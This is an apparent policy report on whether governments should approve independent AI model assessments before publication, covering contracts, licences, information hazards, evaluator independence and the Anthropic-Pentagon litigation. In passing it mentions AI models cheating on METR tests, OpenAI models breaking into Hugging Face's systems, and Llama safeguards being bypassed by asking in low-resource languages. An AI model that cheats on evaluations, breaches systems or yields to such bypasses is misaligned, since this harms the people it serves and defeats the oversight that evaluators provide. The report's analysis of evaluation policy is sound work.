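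The framework is mainly about release approval, but a secret set of testing rules could easily contain terms about test results. It might require the government's own findings to stay confidential, or ask developers not to let outside assessors publish during the government's review. Only a small group knows whether it contains either term. The second would affect independent assessors only through the developers they depend on, because an unpublished framework is not a statute and can't bind a university team that has signed nothing.

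In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for a public framework developed with Congress and, within 30 days, an unclassified explanation of the standards the administration uses to limit access to models. They would accept a classified annex. Their questions concerned access to models, so an answer might not have covered the publication of findings.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often challenges the executive branch in court, tried to get the framework by requesting the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then suing. Hale (2026) reported on the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Less than two weeks later, the government had handed over 132 pages.

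Almost all of the text was redacted, so the documents don't show whether the framework contains publication rules. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from the pages except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that the suit would continue and that the two sides expected to agree soon on a schedule for producing more records.

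Unlike letters from Congress, the lawsuit requires the government to defend what it withholds. Under the Act, an agency must tie each redaction to a legal exemption, such as those for classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations, and a judge may read the unredacted pages to check. Someone could try the same route to get CAISI's unpublished assessments. The government would probably invoke both the trade secret and national security exemptions for a report on an unreleased model, but it would have a harder time withholding all of a report on a public model tested with public benchmarks. The FRONTIER Act would close this route for the assessments that licensed assessors file with the Commerce Department.

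### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News noted in early November that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor them.

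On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The terms reported so far include neither a duty to publish the auditors' findings nor a right for the government to review them first. Unless the January standards deal with publication, whether the findings are published will depend on the contract between each company and its auditor. This is more likely because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company could sign a contract that keeps the report private and later have no obligation to reopen it.

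Private reports are normal in commercial auditing. Many cloud companies, for instance, commission a security audit known as SOC 2. The full report is for the company, its customers and a few others, who usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. A company can also commission a shorter public version, known as SOC 3, which leaves out the detailed tests and their results. If audits under the accord follow this model, the public might learn that an auditor had approved a developer's controls without learning which ones the auditor tested or which failed.

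The accord is only a promise by the companies, and it binds auditors only through the contracts they sign. It doesn't affect assessors whom the companies don't hire. Its focus on internal controls suggests that auditors may spend more time reviewing procedures than testing models. Their reports would then contain few dangerous technical details but a lot of commercially sensitive material.

### How access contracts control findings

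A contract for special access to a model usually begins by defining confidential information, and much of the developer's power comes from how broad that definition is. A narrow definition might cover the model's weights, its training methods and anything marked secret. A broad one covers everything the assessor learns through the access, including the model's answers and the assessor's own scores, so the assessor can't publish the result of a test it designed itself unless the developer agrees.

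The next important clause covers review. It may let the developer see a draft and point out confidential material, leaving the assessor to decide what to do, or it may forbid publication without the developer's written consent. Even a mild-sounding clause can delay a report for months if it gives the developer "a reasonable time" to review without setting a number of days. Where new models appear every few weeks, a delayed report may describe a model that few people still use.

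If an assessor publishes in breach of its contract, the developer can sue for damages or, if it learns of the plan early enough, ask a court to stop publication. It may rarely need to go to court, because an assessor who loses access can't test the next model, and other developers may hesitate to work with someone who broke an agreement. The fear of losing access also affects assessors whose contracts give them more freedom to publish, since developers don't have to renew their access. Assessors may therefore soften their findings even when the developer hasn't asked to review them.

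Developers don't always use their power over publication, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows. But a reader who sees only the published report can't easily tell a light review from a heavy one. If the contract is secret, the reader may not even know there was a review.

These contracts bind only the people who sign them, so they don't bind a journalist who obtains a suppressed report. Trade secret law can still be a problem for a journalist who knows that the source broke a duty of confidence. A contract also can't stop every disclosure by the assessor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An assessor who found that a developer had lied to a regulator could therefore tell the regulator. The Act gives no similar protection for telling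 the public, and it may not protect an assessor who reports a dangerous model to the government, because a dangerous model doesn't necessarily break any law.

### Terms of service

Assessors who use a public model don't sign a special contract, but they accept the developer's terms of service. These terms don't usually prohibit publishing test results. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, for example, OpenAI welcomed research papers based on its programming interface and made advance notice optional.

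Developers' terms often forbid things that assessors need to do. They commonly prohibit getting around safeguards, extracting data automatically or trying to discover how a model works. Assessors who test safeguards have to try to get around them, and a large test may look like automated data extraction. Publication then exposes the assessors, because their reports describe in detail how they broke the terms.

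A developer can respond to a published assessment by closing the assessor's account, without going to court or giving a reason. Gary Marcus and the film concept artist Reid Southen described one case in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). Southen had shown that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after the first results came out, and again after Southen opened a new account and reported more. The findings remained, but the bans made it harder and more expensive to add to them. Such bans punish assessors after publication rather than requiring permission beforehand, but an assessor who expects to lose an account may decide not to publish, or may ask the company first. Some developers have offered safe harbours to reduce that fear.

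Terms of service matter less for open-weight models. An assessor who has downloaded the weights can run the model on rented or private computers, so the developer has no account to close. The developer may still have a licence to enforce, but many open-weight licences place few limits on research. This is another reason why so much of the published independent testing, including by governments, covers Chinese models, whose developers gave up the easiest means of control when they released the weights.

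### Software licences that banned benchmark results

Software companies went further decades ago by writing bans on publishing test results into their standard licences. The best-known example is Oracle's. In 1983, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and two colleagues published *Benchmarking Database Systems*, which introduced a common set of tests for comparing database products. Oracle's database did badly in the group's tests, and the company reportedly complained to the university. Oracle then added a licence term forbidding customers to disclose benchmark results without its consent. Other vendors copied it, and people in the industry still call such a term a "DeWitt clause".

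A DeWitt clause is a private form of approval before publication. It covers the product's measured performance and applies to every customer, whether or not they have received secret information. An AI developer's confidentiality agreement is at least based on the claim that the assessor has learned something private, whereas anyone with a copy of the software could time it and produce the results that a DeWitt clause restricts.

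Researchers partly got around it by leaving out the product's name. *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2009), by Andrew Pavlo, DeWitt and others, compared two named systems with a commercial database called only "DBMS-X". The paper could still support general conclusions about types of database, but a customer deciding whether to buy a particular product could not use it, and other researchers could not easily check the result.

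In 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, sued Network Associates over one of these bans. The company, which made the McAfee antivirus programs, had told customers that they could not disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without its consent. In 1999 the magazine Network World reviewed several firewalls, including one from Network Associates, without asking permission, and the company objected, citing this rule. Network Associates said it wanted to make sure reviewers tested the current version of its software.

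The court ruled for the state in *People v. Network Associates* (2003) and barred the company from using the language. Network Associates had presented the ban as one of the "rules and regulations" for installing the software, which could lead customers to think that a public authority backed it. The ban also didn't appear in the licence agreement, which claimed to contain all the terms. The court therefore found the wording deceptive. It didn't decide whether a company could enforce a plainly worded ban that customers had agreed to, and DeWitt clauses remained common.

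Competition has done more than that ruling to weaken them. Databricks, a data company, dropped its clause in 2021 while trying to publicize favourable benchmark results. Amazon Web Services has long let customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include enough information for others to repeat the test and let Amazon benchmark their products in return. The first condition resembles good scientific practice, and an honest assessor would probably meet it anyway.

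Congress has also limited such bans, though mainly for consumers. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that prevent individual customers from publishing a review or "performance assessment" of what they bought. A researcher who tests a chatbot through a personal subscription could plausibly rely on the Act if the developer's terms banned publication. The Act doesn't protect the disclosure of trade secrets, and it doesn't cover negotiated contracts, so it doesn't help an assessor with special access. It also doesn't clearly help a university or non-profit that opens an account in its own name, because it protects reviews by individuals.

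## What are the arguments for requiring approval?

Almost nobody has argued publicly that a government should have to approve independent AI assessments before publication. Scher comes closest, treating such review as one possible way to enforce a treaty. Many people hold beliefs that could support requiring approval, such as that some findings help attackers or that some assessors are biased. But they usually propose milder measures, such as having assessors leave out dangerous details or disclose who funds them. The argument from those beliefs to required government approval is mostly this report's reconstruction.

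### Findings that help an attacker

The strongest argument is about information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. Suppose a team tests five public models and finds that one gives competent help with a biological weapon, but only when the user phrases the request a certain way. An attacker who read the full report would learn which model to use and how to phrase the request, and might also learn that the attempt was worth making. An official who saw the report first could remove the phrasing, and perhaps the model's name.

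Researchers who study what information to share about AI tests generally agree that disclosure can be hazardous. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which is about exchanges between government institutes, warns that leaked test methods could help malicious actors elicit the abilities being tested for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also regards methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive, but adds that a company or country may want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. On this view, a warning is often worth sharing even when the method behind it is hazardous to disclose.

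The US administration may have had similar reasons for stopping CAISI's public reports in June. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move intensified a debate over how to balance innovation with national security. The administration hasn't applied that reasoning to assessors outside the government.

The main reply is that assessors who handle dangerous material already withhold much of it. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, withholds anything it considers an information hazard. It decides by using a list called the BioTIER refusal set, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. It reports only summary statistics and doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests.

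Developers withhold similar material. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta ran private tests on laboratory work that leads directly to harmful biological agents or to stand-ins for them. It published aggregated results, which put the model at or below the level of comparable open models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorted the contents of biological tests into tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public tier includes the research question and the general area of biology.

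Assessors can also avoid producing hazardous material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often measure how much a model helps with harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. These tests provide less direct evidence about weapons, but their results are much safer to publish.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) think the field already withholds too much. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, they use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as their example. Its release in April 2026 came with a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, but key sections of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the claims that mattered most for safety. The researchers regard this as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable.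 If they are right, an approval requirement would add another point at which information could be withheld, when the material is already hard to check.

A reader also can't easily tell whether a developer cut a passage because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. METR (2026) was able to check this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic gave it the unredacted text. METR assessed the scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's, and whether the missing text was material.

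These practices don't cover an assessor who has no such policy or has poor judgement, and they don't settle honest disagreements. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* publicly concluded that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, and gave help with recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA as an example. A cautious reviewer might have blocked publication because the finding tells potential attackers that a model could help them. But the paper used the same finding to argue for better benchmarks and broader interventions, and policymakers could hardly have acted on the danger without knowing about it. Under an approval law, an official would have made the decision instead of RAND, but it would have been just as difficult.

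The argument is therefore strong for prompts, test items and detailed methods, but weak for scores and general conclusions. It also supports a professional norm better than a law, because the people most likely to post a working attack carelessly are also the least likely to apply for a permit.

### Dangers an assessor can't recognise

Even a careful assessor may publish a dangerous detail if recognising the danger requires secret information. For example, a model might suggest a change to a laboratory procedure that looks routine to a university biologist, but a government scientist with access to secret files might know that it solves a problem that once held up a weapons programme. An intelligence agency might also know that a hostile group already uses the model, which would be a reason to delay the report.

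The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the premise. It notes that relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, is often classified. It also warns that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The report lists these as obstacles to assessing the risk. No known advocate has used them to argue for compulsory approval, but one easily could. A permit could even help assessors if the law protected permit holders from later prosecution.

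Assessors can already ask for advice without a law, as SecureBio does. They might not think to ask when they don't suspect a problem, so they could decide in advance to seek advice on every report about certain subjects. For instance, an assessor could show every report on work with dangerous pathogens to an expert with a security clearance, even if the report seems routine. A law could require the same consultation and still leave the final decision to the author.

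A veto is harder to justify because the official may be unable to explain it. Access to classified information makes the official better informed, but if the reason for refusal is classified, neither the assessor nor readers can judge whether it is sound. This makes a mistake or an abuse harder to detect.

Officials have gaps in their knowledge too. An expert on pathogens may not know how a small change in prompting or tools can turn a model's useless answer into a useful one, while assessors work on this professionally. Government expertise is also spread across agencies. The Energy Department has most of the expertise on nuclear weapons, and the NSA has much of the expertise on cyberattacks. A single review office would need quick help from all of them on each report.

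This argument nevertheless gives the government the most distinctive role, because nobody else can supply the missing knowledge. It applies to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and to some cyberattacks, but hardly applies to tests of whether a model discriminates against job applicants or gives bad legal advice.

### Harmless reports that reveal a secret together

Two reports that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and intelligence agencies have relied on it for decades to withhold records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service might learn a secret by piecing together seemingly unimportant details. The 2009 executive order on classified information allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination revealed something that met the standard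 for classification. No known advocate has applied the theory to independent AI assessments.

Such an advocate could point to how assessors divide up their work. One team might report that a model contains detailed information about toxic chemicals but that its safeguards block requests for it. Another might find that the same model's safeguards work badly in certain languages. For example, The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that testers in a US government exercise got Meta's Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Anyone who read both teams' reports would know what to ask and in which language. The teams might not know about each other, but an agency that received every report before publication could notice the connection.

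The trouble with this argument is that an official could use it to refuse almost any report, because almost any fact could complete a dangerous combination. The official would not have to reveal what the combination was. The agency would also control only the last report in a combination, since by the time it noticed the danger, the first would already be public, and others might come from abroad.

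A refusal can also reveal information. If an agency blocked a dull report about safeguards in Gujarati, the researchers would learn that the subject mattered. The agency could forbid them to mention the refusal, but then outsiders could not tell how often it used its power to block reports.

An attacker could have an AI model read every published assessment and look for pieces that are dangerous in combination, which makes this risk more realistic. But an assessor could run the same search before publishing, so an agency is no longer the only body that could plausibly keep track of the whole literature. An assessor still can't check whether a report would be dangerous in combination with a classified fact. That danger is real, but consulting a cleared expert would address it as effectively as any special rule about combinations.

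### Wrong or partisan assessments

An assessment can also do harm by being wrong. A hospital might rely on a model that an assessor mistakenly found safe, or legislators might react to a danger that doesn't exist. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed companies, so a report that one of their models had escaped its controls could move a share price within minutes, even though another team might need weeks to repeat the test. A government check on methods and conflicts of interest could stop some bad reports before they did damage. No known advocate has proposed a permit on these grounds, but in autumn 2026 critics of the assessors made many criticisms that could be used to argue for one.

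The criticism grew after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September to "embedded" evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. In response, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were subject to the rules for accountants.

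Two days later, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, partly for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety work. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and one lead investigator of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

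On 21 September, the Foundation for Freedom Online attacked the evaluators on political grounds in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The group, which campaigns against online censorship, called them "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and compared them to the people who had policed disinformation on social media. It objected to the political views of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the US government.

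In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) made a more structural criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR. It argued that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. In December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found gaps in the forum's independence standard, AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does not address an assessor's hope of being invited back.

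The assessors have responded to some of these concerns. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. SecureBio accepts payment for some assessments, but none that depends on the result. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to judging its models.

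METR has also criticised the company it is supposedly too close to. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic planned changes, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drops the complaint about presentation but still recommends a larger, better-designed survey. These criticisms are evidence against crude favouritism, but they can't rule out subtler effects of friendship or shared beliefs, such as an assessor never thinking to ask certain questions.

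Government approval would not solve the neutrality problem, because the approving official would have superiors who have their own interests. PBS News reports that CAISI's informal reporting to the White House has already raised concerns about its independence. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its own framework. Critics of an independent assessor can at least read its reports and donor list.

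An official also might not know which results were right. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for NPR, describes questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how they counted cheating. An official asked to approve the correct one would have had no better basis for choosing than METR did.

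### Why poor quality calls for a different rule

Quality and secrecy are often mentioned together as reasons for review, but they require almost opposite treatment. A secrecy rule is meant to stop true information that people could misuse, while a quality rule is meant to stop false or misleading information. The most dangerous report may therefore be accurate in every detail, and a careless one may contain nothing an attacker could use.

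Removing the methods from a report makes it safer but makes its errors harder to find. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists letting outsiders examine how a test worked as one of the benefits of publication. If an official removed the methods to keep them secret, readers would have to take the conclusion on trust, which critics of the assessors don't want to do. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest a partial remedy in which the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

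The reviewers would also need different skills. A weapons expert can spot a dangerous passage by reading it, but checking a result may require a statistician, the raw data and days of repeated tests. An official with the power to review both security and accuracy could block an accurate but embarrassing report by criticising its methods, which is easier to defend in public than citing national security.

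Correcting errors can also usually wait until after publication. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds mistakes or changes its mind, and rival assessors can publish their own results. A correction may never reach everyone who saw the original, but it improves what the public knows. If an assessment reveals a method to an attacker, however, nothing published later can take that knowledge away.

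Financial law already applies this distinction to opinions that move share prices. Credit rating agencies that want official recognition in the United States must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and manage their conflicts of interest, but the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 forbids the commission to regulate the substance of their ratings. Prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly spreads a false report to profit from the fall in a share price, but only afterwards. A permit system for AI assessments would create a new problem, because officials would hold findings that could move share prices before investors saw them.

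Governments that want better assessments have so far mostly offered guidance. In July 2026, an international network that includes the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan issued advice on good practice for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The quality argument is a good reason for such guidance and for stricter disclosure of funding, jobs and methods, but it is very little reason to require a permit. The critics of autumn 2026 would not all welcome a permit requirement, since Foundation for Freedom Online objects to the evaluators' ties to government.

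### Publication can't be undone

Nobody can recall a report once it has spread, whereas an agency that wrongly delays one can still release it later. This seems to favour waiting whenever there is doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that if someone announces a dangerous capability in a tool that is already available, there may be little anyone can do about the risk. But it concludes that better assessment should come earlier, before severe risks arise. The argument that irreversibility justifies requiring approval for assessments is a reconstruction, not one the report makes.

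The importance of the asymmetry depends partly on how the model is released. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can repair its safeguards, and a short delay in publishing may remove most of the danger. A fixed embargo would provide that delay without requiring government approval. If the weights are public, the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a short delay helps little. Only lasting secrecy would help, and anyone with the weights could end it by repeating the test and publishing the results.

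Reviewing every report does more good than harm when p × H × s is greater than C, where p is the chance that a report is dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous report does if published, s is the share of that harm that review prevents, and C is the average harm from delaying a report.

People can easily overestimate s, because review prevents harm only if the official notices the danger and the attacker doesn't get the same information elsewhere. If officials caught 60% of dangerous reports, and half of the harm from those would have happened anyway, s would be 30%. If each day of delay cost $2,000 in staff time and lost usefulness, C would be $60,000 per report for a 30-day review. The other figures in the table are also invented, only to show how the comparison works.

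| Kind of report | Chance it is dangerous (p) | Harm if published (H) | Share prevented (s) | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay (C) | Favours review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological test with full methods | 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 30% | $150,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| The same, after the assessor removes hazardous details | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | 30% | $15,000 | $60,000 | No |
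| Benchmark score for a public chatbot | 1 in 1,000,000 | $500 million | 5% | $25 | $60,000 | No |
| Report with a tiny chance of enabling a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 trillion | 10% | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in what the assessor does before an official gets involved. With these values for H, s and C, review is worthwhile if more than one report in 2,500 is dangerous. Assessors can bring the rate below that by voluntarily making good cuts of their own, so the case for review depends on the danger that remains afterwards. The third row shows why a rule for all assessments is hard to defend even if we accept its supporters' reasoning, since most assessments are much more like a chatbot benchmark than a weapons test.

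The last row is the most persuasive version of the argument and also the least reliable. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability favours review, and the same reasoning would require permits for biology textbooks and journal articles. It also leaves out catastrophes that publication might prevent by leading a developer to fix its safeguards or a government to prepare. If the 30-day delay had a one-in-a-million chance of allowing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost of delaying that report would rise by $1 million, ten times the expected harm that review prevents.

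The comparison also depends on how fast the agency works. If reviewing the detailed biological test in the first row took 90 days instead of 30, the delay would cost $180,000, and review would no longer be worthwhile even for that test.

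## What are the arguments against it for research and safety?

The case for approval assumes that officials would judge each report only by the harm publishing it could do. They might not, because they would work for a government that buys AI, promotes the American AI industry and has spent much of 2026 in court against one of the industry's largest developers. Few people have written against an approval rule, so most of the evidence comes from related disputes over military contracts, terms of service and drug trials.

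### The government has a stake in the results

The US government is a large customer of AI companies. In July 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later, Anthropic announced a deal to supply its model Claude to all three branches of government. If an assessor then found that Claude leaked confidential files, the report would embarrass the officials who had chosen Claude, and they could easily call the report a security risk.

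The government also wants American developers to succeed. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that the administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials with that aim have a reason to welcome reports of weaknesses in Chinese models and to dislike similar reports about American ones. CAISI's publications since the June halt fit this pattern, though they don't prove the motive. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

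Sometimes the government is hostile to a developer instead. In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

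Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) forbade the agencies to carry out the president's directive and forbade the department to enforce the label or the ban on contractors. The department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Lin gave her reasons in a separate opinion, writing that "This appears to be classic First Amendment retaliation", according to NPR's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). At that stage she was deciding only whether Anthropic was likely to win.

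In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had penalized the company without first following the procedure the Constitution requires, and had broken the procurement law on which Hegseth relied. The evidence included the department's own four-page memo, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

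On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label that Hegseth had imposed under a different law. It ruled by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected in late November that the court would agree to do so.

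The courts disagree about why the government acted, and neither case involved an independent assessment. But the conflict of interest doesn't depend on who was right. The two sides disagreed about whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons and whether its restrictions were a danger, and an outside assessor could test both. A report that Claude often misidentified targets would have helped Anthropic, and a report that it refused lawful military requests would have helped the department. An approval rule would have let the government, a party to the lawsuit, decide whether the public saw either report.

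Readers could not easily correct for the bias, because its direction might change. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a risk, but also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government would have wanted to show that Claude was dangerous in the first case and dependable in the second.

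Supporters of approval could reply that governments manage such conflicts elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges drugs that other parts of the government buy in huge quantities, and few people think this makes its judgements worthless. Congress could give the power to approve AI reports to an agency that buys no AI and whose head the president can't easily dismiss. The courts can help too, since Lin's injunction came only 27 days after the president's order.

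A separate agency would reduce the problem, but courts would probably help a small assessor less than they helped Anthropic. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue, so it had a strong reason to hire lawyers and spend more than five months in court. A university team with one blocked report would have less reason to sue. When the Washington court refused to suspend the label in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court would see even less harm in a team being unable to publish a paper.

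### How many models appear during a 60-day review

Even a neutral official would take time to approve a report, and newer models may come out in the meantime. On 18 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If an assessor with early access had finished a report on the first of those models the day it came out, and an agency had then taken 60 days to approve it, the report would have appeared at least 11 days after the fourth model.

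Most assessors would be further behind, because they can't start until the model is public. Google's four releases in 49 days were 16.3 days apart on average, and the table assumes that this pace continues. The estimated number of newer models released before a report is published is the days of testing plus the days of review, divided by 16.3 and rounded down.

| Length of review | Newer models if the report is ready on release day | Newer models if testing takes three weeks |
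|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1 |
| 14 days | 0 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1 | 3 |
| 60 days | 3 | 4 |
| 90 days | 5 | 6 |

Seven weeks is a short sample, and Google may not keep up that pace. If a developer released a model only every 90 days, a report that took three weeks to prepare and 60 days to approve would come out nine days before the next model. But the table counts only Google's models, and most customers compare models from several developers.

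The delay would also apply only to independent assessments, not to the developer's own test results, which usually come out with the model. For two months or more, customers and journalists would have only the developer's figures. Many customers would choose a model during that time.

A late report can still be useful. Copies of an open-weight model don't change after people download them, and many businesses keep using an older version because their software depends on it. A weakness in one model may also persist in its successors if the developer reuses the same training data or safeguards. Researchers who study long-term trends also need old results, as METR did when it fell back on the trend to interpret its GPT-5.6 tests. A report loses most of its value if the developer has since replaced the safeguard it covers, or if readers have already made the decision it could have informed.

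An agency could shorten the delay by starting its review before the model's release. Under the voluntary federal framework, the government can get access up to 30 days early. If an outside assessor got access at the same time and finished quickly, much of the review could be over by release day. But this would help only assessors whom the developer trusts with an unreleased model. A team that relied on a public account would face the whole delay, so the rule would let the assessors with the closest ties to the companies publish sooner.

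### Topics that researchers would avoid

An approval requirement would lead some researchers to choose a different subject, so some assessments would never reach the agency. There is good reason to expect this, but little direct evidence of it from AI research.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies' terms of service in effect threatened safety researchers with bans or lawsuits. They said that much of the published work came from labs directly connected to the companies, while thousands of less well-connected researchers might not want to take the risk. The signatories knew the field well, but the number of signatures doesn't measure how many projects were abandoned, and the memo contains no survey.

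In Anthropic's lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's measures against Anthropic threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. They were supporting Anthropic in the case, and they described a general fear rather than specific studies that anyone had dropped.

Other fields have better survey data. In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a survey of a little over 400 computer security researchers. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The question was about cooperating with the company, so the figure doesn't show how many would have avoided the research itself.

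Joanna Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) comes closer to that question. In 2003, critics in Congress challenged a list of federal health research grants, many for studies of sexual behaviour. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics. About a tenth said the controversy had made them more determined to finish and publicize their work.

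Those percentages don't apply directly to AI assessments. Kempner surveyed scientists whom politicians had already singled out and who depended on government grants, which many AI assessors don't. But the pressure came from the government, as it would under an approval rule, and the scientists changed their plans although no law stopped them from publishing. A formal power to block their papers could plausibly have had a larger effect.

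A permit that protected its holder from prosecution might encourage a few teams, such as those that test what models know about chemical weapons. For most assessors of public models, it would remove a small legal risk but add the possibility of being refused permission to publish.

A doctoral student might face that choice. Suppose one project tests whether models help with biological weapons and has a 20% chance of being refused publication, while another tests whether models give good tax advice and needs no permit. The student might well believe the weapons project is more important and still choose tax advice, because a year's work that can't be published could end an academic career. A large organisation could spread the risk over many reports and pay lawyers to deal with the agency.

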